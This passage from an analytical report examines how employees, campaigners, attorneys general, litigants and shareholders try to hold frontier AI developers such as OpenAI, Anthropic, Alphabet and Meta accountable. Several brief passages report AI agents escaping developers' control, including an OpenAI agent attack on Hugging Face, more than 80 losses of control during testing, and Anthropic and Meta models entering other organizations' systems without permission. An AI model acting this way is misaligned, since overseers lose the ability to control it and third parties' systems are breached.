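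Much of this had started before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't be credited with all of it. Amodei had signed the July letter. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had said on a podcast that month that companies might have to pace development. The Hugging Face attack had frightened people across the industry. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives dates for four bills. Sponsors had introduced or announced three of them before Coxon resigned, and the sponsors of the fourth, announced the day after, cited the attack. President Trump dismissed the executives' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

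Coxon most likely got executives to say sooner what they were already close to saying, and made silence more awkward for them. Altman's promise about evaluators is the most valuable result, because outsiders can check whether he keeps it. Coxon's departure did little harm to the cause, because he worked on making models more capable and Anthropic lost no safety staff. A safety researcher's resignation may leave a company's models less well tested, so it needs a larger public effect to make up for that.

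Later resignations will probably attract less attention. Coxon benefited from leaving two months after the most alarming incident the industry had seen and shortly before Anthropic's public offering. An employee who leaves quietly gives up the same salary and gains almost no influence.

### Whether to take the job at all

People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether to work for the companies building it. The case for joining is that insiders can threaten to resign and take part in decisions that outsiders never hear about. Good customs also survive only if employees keep practicing them. For example, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff could openly disagree and consult outside experts. If everyone cautious refused these jobs, companies would fill them with people who cared less.

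Opponents say that insiders speed up the technology they fear. This is obvious for someone like Coxon, but safety work can have the same effect. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted. Safety staff also lend credibility to their employer, which can point to them when a regulator asks whether it takes the risks seriously.

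Employees may also absorb their company's outlook. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If every company's employees reason this way, the race continues even though none of them approves of it. Hubinger's statement suggests that staff still believe in the danger. They may just find reasons to keep building, so asking them how worried they are would not show whether they had absorbed the company's outlook.

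Former staff disagree. Coxon thinks that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helped announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people consider both whether to leave and how to use their leverage if they stay. The three dismissed researchers remain proud of their work and urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. The career advice group 80,000 Hours asked people who work on AI risk whether to take jobs that advance AI's capabilities, and their anonymous answers also conflicted.

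All this testimony is biased, because people who resign in protest are the ones the company disappointed most, and those who stay have large salaries to justify. Records of what happened when safety staff objected to a release would be better evidence. If the objections often led to changes that managers had not already planned, insiders have real influence. Researchers could also ask recruits, before they join, to write down what would make them resign or speak out. Several years later, someone outside the company would check whether those things had happened and what each recruit did. Researchers could also compare how much of a safety team's work ends up in products with how much of it limits those products.

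Until someone collects such evidence, the type of job is probably the best guide. A person who runs dangerous-capability tests, secures models against theft or briefs a board committee can stop or report a problem. A person who makes pretraining more efficient speeds up the race every day and may never get a chance to slow it. Before accepting the offer and the shares, anyone can also run the second test on their own by giving a friend a written list of reasons that would make them quit.

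### What outside groups can add

Legal advice is the most urgent need, because whistleblowers tend to make mistakes before they speak to a lawyer. To find the source of a leak, companies check who opened the document unusually often and who had complained about the same problem, according to Astral Codex Ten. Raising a concern internally is usually the responsible first step, but it also identifies the employee if the story later gets out. Psst, a nonprofit that gives confidential legal advice to technology workers, can help employees plan each step in advance. It also advises people who intend to resign. Some of them may be able to get what they want by threatening to quit, and others may need help dealing with the press.

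Replacing lost equity is expensive. Kokotajlo's stake alone would have paid for more than six years of a specialist's work at Forethought's rate, and senior researchers now have far more to lose. A fund could still help by guaranteeing a smaller sum. For example, $3 million would give ten people $300,000 each for legal fees and living costs. The fund might not have to pay out in full, because a company that knows an employee can afford to fight has more reason to back down, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo. The fund would need to avoid paying for particular disclosures, because the company could then easily discredit them.

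Outside groups could also run secure channels that hold an employee's encrypted report until a second person reports the same problem. Neither employee would have to come forward first, and two matching accounts are harder to dismiss as a personal grievance. This would suit cases like the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when different people noticed early warning signs of different parts of the problem.

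The easiest thing to ask of a company is to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded, has campaigned for this since 2025. If the policy is public, lawyers can check whether a report can reach the board without passing through the managers it concerns, who investigates complaints about the chief executive, and whether contractors can use the system. Campaigners could also ask OpenAI for a direct reporting route to its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic for one to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

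## Campaigns and lawsuits over OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, some former OpenAI employees, who have no vote at the company, joined legal experts and nonprofits in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its restructuring plan. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. The attorneys general could go to court to stop this, and by October they had made OpenAI keep part of the nonprofit's control.

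### Why a charity cannot simply give up control

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. They can sell those assets only at a fair price and only if the sale serves that purpose. The people a charity exists to help are often too numerous to sue on their own behalf, so the state attorney general represents them. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states supervise it.

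The nonprofit's assets included control of the business. If the business wanted to buy its independence, an attorney general could first ask whether the price was fair. It was harder to decide whether any price would be enough, because a charity that exists to make AGI safe may serve that purpose better with the power to stop a dangerous release than with a large sum of money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) relied mainly on this second argument.

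Most AI companies are not controlled by a charity. Anthropic has always been a for-profit PBC, and Google, Meta and SpaceX are conventional companies. Charity law would not stop Anthropic's shareholders from voting to drop its PBC status. A campaign like the one against OpenAI would therefore have no legal basis at OpenAI's main competitors.

### The plan and its reversal

From 2019, OpenAI ran its business through a company that capped investors' profits and passed anything above the caps to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed replacing this company with a PBC that had ordinary shares and would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in return and spend its money on areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted conventional equity if they were to provide that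 much.

Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general the following April. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent the first letter, *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which asked California to sue, halt the plan and move the charity's assets to one or more nonprofits with independent boards. Eight days later, the Not For Private Gain letter urged the attorneys general to keep control of AGI with the charity. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

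Twelve former employees also submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They wrote that nonprofit control had been a crucial part of the company's strategy and helped it attract and keep staff. Their account was useful because outsiders could not easily show what OpenAI had told the people it recruited.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a PBC with ordinary shares and no profit caps. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) called this a possible step in the right direction. It asked for details because Delaware law by default would require the new company's directors only to balance the mission against other interests. The attorneys general negotiated for five more months before agreeing not to object.

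### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General protects the foundation's power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that can vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the special stock that carries these rights. But Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

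The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, but does not have to publish it.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this test. Only independent directors may serve on the audit, pay and nominating committees. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties to each.

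The attorney general's office also gained a continuing role. Senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's rights, or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review any of these changes and charge the foundation for reasonable costs.

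This notice gives an attorney general who objects three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, but no power to veto. The agreement sets no fines for breaking it. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Campaigners are not parties to it, so they have to persuade the attorney general to enforce it.

### How much changed

The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison. The warrant in the last row is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

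| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block actions on safety and security |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost no power | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreement |
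| Nonprofit has the right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

Outside pressure prevented a large loss of control but did not give the public more than it had before. The nonprofit still lost its general authority over the business, its claim to any enormous profits, and its right to decide what happens to AGI. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards the foundation for fast growth, which could make it reluctant to delay a model.

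The outcome is closer to the open letter's goals than to the petition's. The letter called for the charity to keep control, and the charity has kept control over safety. Almost the same people still direct both the foundation and the company, although the petition called for a genuinely independent board.

### Who deserves the credit

The attorneys general were probably the most important cause of OpenAI's change of plan, since only they could enforce the public's interest in the charity. Delaware opened its review in October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says California's investigation lasted a year and a half, which suggests it began even earlier. Delaware says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement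 and prompting" from both offices. OpenAI's announcement also gave its discussions with them as a reason, so the claim doesn't rest only on officials who may want credit.

OpenAI also credited "civic leaders", but this is weaker evidence that the campaigners influenced the decision, because a company can easily thank critics who had no influence. The reversal came 18 days after the open letter, when both states had already been investigating for months. A board could hardly have redesigned such a large transaction in 18 days unless it had already been considering alternatives.

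The campaigners may have had more influence on the details. They pointed out in May that an ordinary PBC would let directors trade safety against profit, and the final agreement forbids this, but the states' lawyers could have noticed the same problem. Letters between the campaigners and the two offices, or interviews with the officials who negotiated, would help show who first proposed the ban.

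Musk's lawsuit probably mattered less. In November 2024 he asked the court to block an early version of the plan, and the judge refused. On May 1, 2025, four days before OpenAI reversed course, she also dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf. The suit was therefore putting less pressure on OpenAI by then, although other claims were still heading for trial. Musk may have had more effect on the price, because his $97.4 billion offer to take over OpenAI in early 2025 would have made a $30 billion stake for the nonprofit look cheap.

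Investors had pushed for the restructuring. OpenAI told California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that the money it had secured depended on changing that structure soon. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* reports that $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, depended on the change. The deadline gave the attorneys general more leverage, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the money.

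The investors also got most of what they needed. They received ordinary shares without profit caps. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The investors apparently could accept a nonprofit that appoints the directors. Keeping nonprofit control would have been much harder if they had insisted on choosing the board.

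The campaign could have been good value even if its effect was small. Suppose, using invented figures, that it took three specialists a year, cost about $950,000, and raised the chance of keeping nonprofit control from 60% to 70%. Each percentage point would then have cost about $95,000. The campaigners did not have to pay for a lawsuit, a bank or a team of negotiators, because the two states provided all three.

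### Musk's defeat in court

On May 18, 2026, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

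Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sat on its board until 2018. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use his donations for their intended purpose. OpenAI replied that the donations came with no conditions and pointed out that Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoffs as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk said he had not understood the breach until 2023, when a Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI answered that it had created the for-profit business in 2019. Daily Journal reports that, before the trial, the judge twice refused to dismiss the case over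 timing because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

The time limit on suing is a serious problem when a company drifts gradually from its mission. In 2019 OpenAI still had profit caps and full nonprofit control, so a lawsuit would have looked premature, and by the time the change was obvious, it was too late to sue. An agreement with continuing duties, like the one California signed, partly avoids this problem because each new violation gives new grounds for complaint.

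Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, was another obstacle. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, return the gains to the charity, and hold OpenAI to its founding commitments. OpenAI (2026) objected that he had previously sought more than $100 billion for himself. It also argued that under California law only a director, a large enough group of a nonprofit's members, or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. Musk's own expert, Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the one in 2025.

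Musk said he would appeal. His lawsuit did produce evidence that campaigners could not have afforded to obtain themselves. OpenAI's leaders and former directors had to testify, and Kolter's account of the SSC's delays came out at the trial. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, cited evidence from the trial in asking California to revisit the agreement.

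### Whether OpenAI has kept its promises

*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that critics published in October 2026, says that in the first year OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its main criticism is that the two boards overlap, but the agreement allows this, and Christiano's appointment gave the foundation the second separate director it needed.

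The report card's evidence on conflicts of interest is more troubling. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These deals may be fair, and the directors with stakes may have stayed out of the decisions. But the agreement leaves the company's board to judge its own members' independence, so the attorney general has good reason to ask how the board made those judgments.

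On safety, the report card says the foundation must properly staff the SSC, but the agreement requires less. It only obliges the company to provide staff on request, and does not oblige the foundation to ask. The foundation could therefore leave the committee understaffed without clearly breaking the agreement, which is a flaw in the drafting.

OpenAI views the arrangement much more favorably. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that it preserved the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance" and that the attorneys general's changes had improved OpenAI. The first claim is plausible in terms of formal powers, since no other leading developer has a charity that can both appoint its directors and stop a release.

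The company's first yearly report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked it to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether those powers would survive a public offering. California could ask for the same information at its quarterly meetings, but the public would not necessarily learn the answers.

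### Two lawsuits in November 2026

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Although Attorney General Rob Bonta had investigated OpenAI's restructuring under charity law and then overseen the agreement for about a year, he based the suit on laws that apply to any business. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. Its two legal claims are unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community.

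Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If that is true, the regular meetings did not give his office what it needed. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organizations' systems without permission. That supports OpenAI's objection, but also means California could bring similar cases against other developers.

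The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the foundation and the company would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fines, because OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary policy but could not withdraw a court order.

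Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also rely on California's unfair competition law and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

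The nonprofits have a harder case than California. Private plaintiffs must show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, while the attorney general does not have to. California can also point to a particular attack that has already happened. The nonprofits are asking a judge to stop much of an industry because of what it might do, and a judge may well say that legislators should decide that.

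The court order the nonprofits want would apply to all five developers, so unlike a company's promise to pause, it would not require any of them to trust the others. It would also avoid the antitrust problem that an agreement between them would raise, but it would leave out developers in China and elsewhere. The suit could also produce useful internal documents, as Musk's did, if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

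### Which approach gives outsiders the most for their money

| Who acts | Legal ground | Main obstacle | Cost to outside groups | Possible remedy | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners who petition an attorney general | Charity law | The official has to agree to act | Staff time | New terms on control and safety | Nonprofit kept part of its control |
| A donor, such as Musk | Charitable trust and related claims | Standing and time limits | Years of legal fees | Money returned to the charity, perhaps a restructuring undone | Lost on time limits |
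| A state attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Proving unlawful conduct or public harm | None, because taxpayers pay | Court-ordered safeguards, penalties, loss of profits | Undecided |
| Nonprofits, such as Public Citizen | Unfair competition | Proving their own losses | Probably years of legal fees | A halt to development | Undecided |

Petitioning an attorney general is the cheapest of these options and has the best record, though it is based on only one case. It worked when OpenAI needed approval quickly and the officials had a clear legal duty to intervene. A similar letter about Meta would probably achieve much less. A group could still send a state evidence of misleading safety claims, since the laws cited in Bonta's suit apply to every developer.

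OpenAI's planned public offering, which it reportedly expects in 2027 or sooner, may be the next good opportunity. Investors could again press for weaker nonprofit control, and both attorneys general could again refuse. But both are elected, and their successors may care less about the agreement. Outside lawyers could prepare now by drafting the terms they want to keep and finding experts for California to hire. If they wait until OpenAI gives notice of a change, they may have less than three weeks, and the agreement does not require anyone to tell the public about the notice.

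## What investors and shareholder votes can do

Campaigners have to persuade a state official to act, but investors have some direct power over a company. They can set conditions when it is young and needs money, press its managers in private once they own a large stake, and vote at its annual meetings after it goes public.

### Conditions on early money

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, invested in AI companies because he feared the technology. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He sat on DeepMind's board, but his fund owned only about 1% of the company, and Google bought it in 2014.

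In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He wanted a director who shared his worries, so he argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who served on the board until 2024. The investors in that round also gained a limited say over changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

By 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. Anthropic and other companies he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. But he worried that he had sped up the race by helping to found another competitor.

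Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic could easily have raised the money from venture capitalists. If so, his investment did little to speed up AI, but it also gave him little bargaining power, because founders with other offers can refuse any condition they dislike. The crypto exchange FTX later invested $500 million, four times the size of Tallinn's round, and received non-voting shares. Early investors probably do best by asking for things the founders are already inclined to grant, such as a board seat for a safety expert or a veto over changes to the company's mission.

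### Pressure in private

Large shareholders can ask to meet the chief executive. If they get what they want, the public may never know, so their influence is hard to measure. In the best-documented cases at an AI company, such as the investors' campaign to bring Altman back to OpenAI, the investors were protecting their returns.

Index fund managers such as BlackRock own shares in almost every large company, so when one company profits by harming the others, their losses on the others offset the gain. In theory, they should want an AI developer to avoid an accident that would damage the whole economy. But BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, has only 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, so it can explain its concerns to the founders but cannot outvote them.

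### How a shareholder proposal works

Small investors can put a proposal to all shareholders under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. They must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each may submit one proposal of up to 500 words, including the supporting argument, according to Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*.

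The company must then print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting, unless it has a legal ground for leaving it out. The board usually adds its reasons for voting no. Most proposals are only requests, so the board can ignore one even if a majority supports it. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a proposal needs 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second and 25% after that to return in a later year.

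A shareholder proposal is one of the cheapest ways to get a question in front of a company's board. A specialist who spent a month on a proposal would cost about $26,000 at Forethought's rate, and the investor can sell the shares afterward. But the process may not last. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could safely exclude a proposal, but the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests for the 2026 season. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

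In September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority, and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own documents. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the proposal to be approved, probably followed by lawsuits. Without the rule, investors would have to solicit votes themselves, which costs much more than putting a 500-word proposal in the company's mailing. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urges Congress to oppose the change.

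Companies can keep the shareholder proposal process voluntarily. Microsoft agreed in September to apply the existing thresholds for one more year at the request of Paul Chesser, a conservative activist, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Shareholders at other companies could ask for the same agreement.

### The arithmetic of founder control

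If a company's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, a proposal that every other shareholder supports gets 49.9% and fails. At Anthropic, outsiders could not reach 49.9%, because the founders also own some of the ordinary shares.

A proposal can therefore get a low share of the total vote despite strong support from outside shareholders. If insiders cast a fraction *i* of the votes, all against the proposal, and it gets a fraction *s* of all votes, its support among outsiders is *s* / (1 − *i*). For example, if insiders cast 60% of the votes and the proposal gets 25% of the total, then 62.5% of the outside votes were in favor.

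The calculation of outside shareholders' support should use only votes cast. Alphabet's ten-vote shares carry 58.9% of all its votes, but they made up about 68% of the votes counted on shareholder proposals in 2026 because some ordinary shareholders didn't vote. A proposal with 12.2% overall therefore had about 38% of the outside vote. Using 58.9% would give only about 30%.

### What shareholders asked about AI

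The table shows some of the main AI proposals of 2025 and 2026. The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that every ten-vote share was voted as the board recommended. *Meta AGM Results* makes the same assumption about Mark Zuckerberg's shares. Microsoft and Amazon have no special voting stock.

| Company and year | Request | Support | Support without special stock or Zuckerberg's shares |
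|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Independent study of how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | No estimate |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | 12.4% | No estimate |
| Alphabet, 2026 | The same report on AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
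| Meta, 2025 | Report on AI data | 9.9% | No estimate |
| Meta, 2026 | The same report on AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its checks stop customers misusing AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% | Same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI data | 13.4% | Same |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on how data centers affect its climate targets | 20.1% | Same |
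| Amazon, 2026 | The same report on data centers | 18.4% | Same |

None of these proposals addressed whether a company could lose control of a model or who could stop a dangerous release. The closest was the request to give Alphabet's audit committee responsibility for AI, which won little support even among outside shareholders. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board on such matters unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also says some may have thought audit committees were already overstretched. Shareholders might win more support by citing a failed safety test and asking who had told the board about it.

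Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The last drop was probably due more to which proposals were put to a vote than to a change in investors' views. Support for the AI data report barely changed at Alphabet or Meta between 2025 and 2026, while some of the newer proposals, such as one for a workers' council on AI at Amazon, got almost no votes.

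Little changed because of the votes. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, eight months before shareholders voted on the audit committee proposal, and cited the new committee when opposing that proposal. There is no direct evidence that shareholders prompted the committee's creation. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some services in September 2025, more than two months before its shareholders voted on human rights. GeekWire reports that Microsoft acted after finding evidence to support a Guardian investigation into surveillance of Palestinian civilians, so journalists probably deserve more credit for that decision than shareholders.

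The human rights proposal returns to Microsoft's ballot on December 8, 2026. Its backers now hold more than $300 million of stock, up from $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft is a better target than Alphabet or Meta because no founder can decide the result. Winning over a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how investors should vote, may also help. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two main advisers, supported the proposal in 2025, which is rare for a first attempt. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended, though this may be partly because ISS favors proposals that investors would have liked anyway.

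At companies controlled by their founders, shareholder proposals can fail even when nearly all outside votes support them. In 2026, proposals to give every share one vote failed at Alphabet and Meta, despite support from an estimated 96% and 85% of outside votes, respectively. The founders' votes also count toward the thresholds a proposal must meet to be resubmitted. The proposal for an AI data report got less than 15% of the vote at both companies for the second year running, so they could leave it off the ballot in 2027 even though about a third of outside votes supported it.

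Shareholders can also vote against individual directors. Without Zuckerberg's votes, the Meta director John Elkann would have had 44.6% support in 2026. He kept his seat, but directors may take a vote against them more seriously than a request for a report. At a company without controlling founders, the same result could remove a director who had neglected safety.

### Suing over false safety claims

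After a company goes public, investors can also hold it legally responsible for what it tells them. US law lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover losses if the offering document contained a false or misleading statement about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements the company makes later, investors generally have to show that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

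Investors already use these laws against AI companies. *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Microsoft was too optimistic about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI. That case is about sales, but the same rules apply to statements about safety. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had tested whether a model could help people make biological weapons, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders would have a plausible claim.

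Much of what AI companies say about safety is too vague for a court to easily find false. Anthropic's filing, for example, says it will "strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of powerful AI. Experts quoted by Boston 25 News say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force. Even specific statements can leave room for exceptions. Anthropic's filing says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, and the word "generally" allows for the director it cannot appoint alone.

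Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company can warn them that its next model might cause a catastrophe and then release it without violating that law. Damages go to shareholders who lost money, so someone harmed by the model gets nothing unless they also owned stock. The threat of lawsuits may even make companies less open, because a lawyer's safest response is to delete every firm promise.

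The law is therefore most useful for statements about specific facts, such as which tests a company ran, whether it followed its own framework, and how many serious incidents it had. Outside researchers could collect these statements from filings and compare them with what the company publishes elsewhere. An employee who knows that a statement is false can report it to the SEC, whose whistleblower program offers rewards. Shareholders could also ask for precise answers to safety questions, since a company could be held liable for a false answer.

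### Why earlier shareholder campaigns faltered

Campaigns over climate change and social issues have a longer record, and it is discouraging. In the 2010s, activists who had given up on Congress hoped that large fund managers would make companies behave better. Mark Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, argues that working through investors did not let them avoid political opposition. The oil interests and drivers who had blocked a carbon tax also had reason to oppose investors who tried to cut companies' emissions. Once the investors had some visible success, their opponents mobilized and reversed much of it.

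Recent events fit Roe's argument. Cooley found that environmental, social and governance proposals received considerably less support across about 3,000 US companies in 2026. The SEC now wants to abolish the rule that campaigners relied on.

Roe acknowledges the counterarguments that other movements have overcome the same kind of opposition, that campaigns can change public opinion, and that small victories can lead to larger ones, but he answers that none of this has happened so far with shareholder campaigns. The cage-free egg campaigns are a partial counterexample, because they changed much of an industry without a federal law, but they mostly threatened companies' reputations with customers instead of relying on shareholders. Support may also have fallen partly for more ordinary reasons, such as companies having already agreed to the easier requests.

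The politics of AI may be more favorable. Chesser's conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, filed the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, and church pension funds and liberal investors filed others. If Roe is right, shareholders should have the most lasting success with requests close to what governments already accept. California and New York have passed laws requiring safety disclosures, so a request for more disclosure has some political protection. A request to delay a profitable model would face much the same opposition as a law requiring the delay.

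### Selling the shares

Divestment means selling shares in a company because of its conduct. The company loses no money when one investor sells to another, but the sale can hurt it if the share price falls, because new shares then raise less money and employees' stock is worth less. A lower price attracts buyers who don't share the seller's concerns, though, and they tend to push it back up. Refusing to buy new shares withholds money from the company more directly, but it works only if other investors also refuse.

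Investors who sell also give up their votes. If holders of a third of the shares that backed Microsoft's human rights proposal had sold them before the vote to people who vote with the board, support would have been about 18% instead of 26%. This is the reverse of Tallinn's strategy, because investors who don't care take the seller's place.

The best argument for divestment is that it draws attention and frees the seller from a conflict of interest. Opponents of a cause can also use it. In the Ben & Jerry's dispute that Fried and Reiter describe, US states sold Unilever investments at the same time as boycotts, so it is hard to say how much the sales alone achieved.

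An investor who has held shares for three years can sell all but $2,000 worth and still file shareholder proposals, as long as Rule 14a-8 remains in force.

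## Outside evaluators, ratings and audits

Investors, directors and employees can act on a failed safety test only if they hear about it, and companies decide most of what they hear. Outside evaluators examine a company's models, and sometimes its records and staff, and report to people who don't answer to its managers.

### What makes scrutiny work

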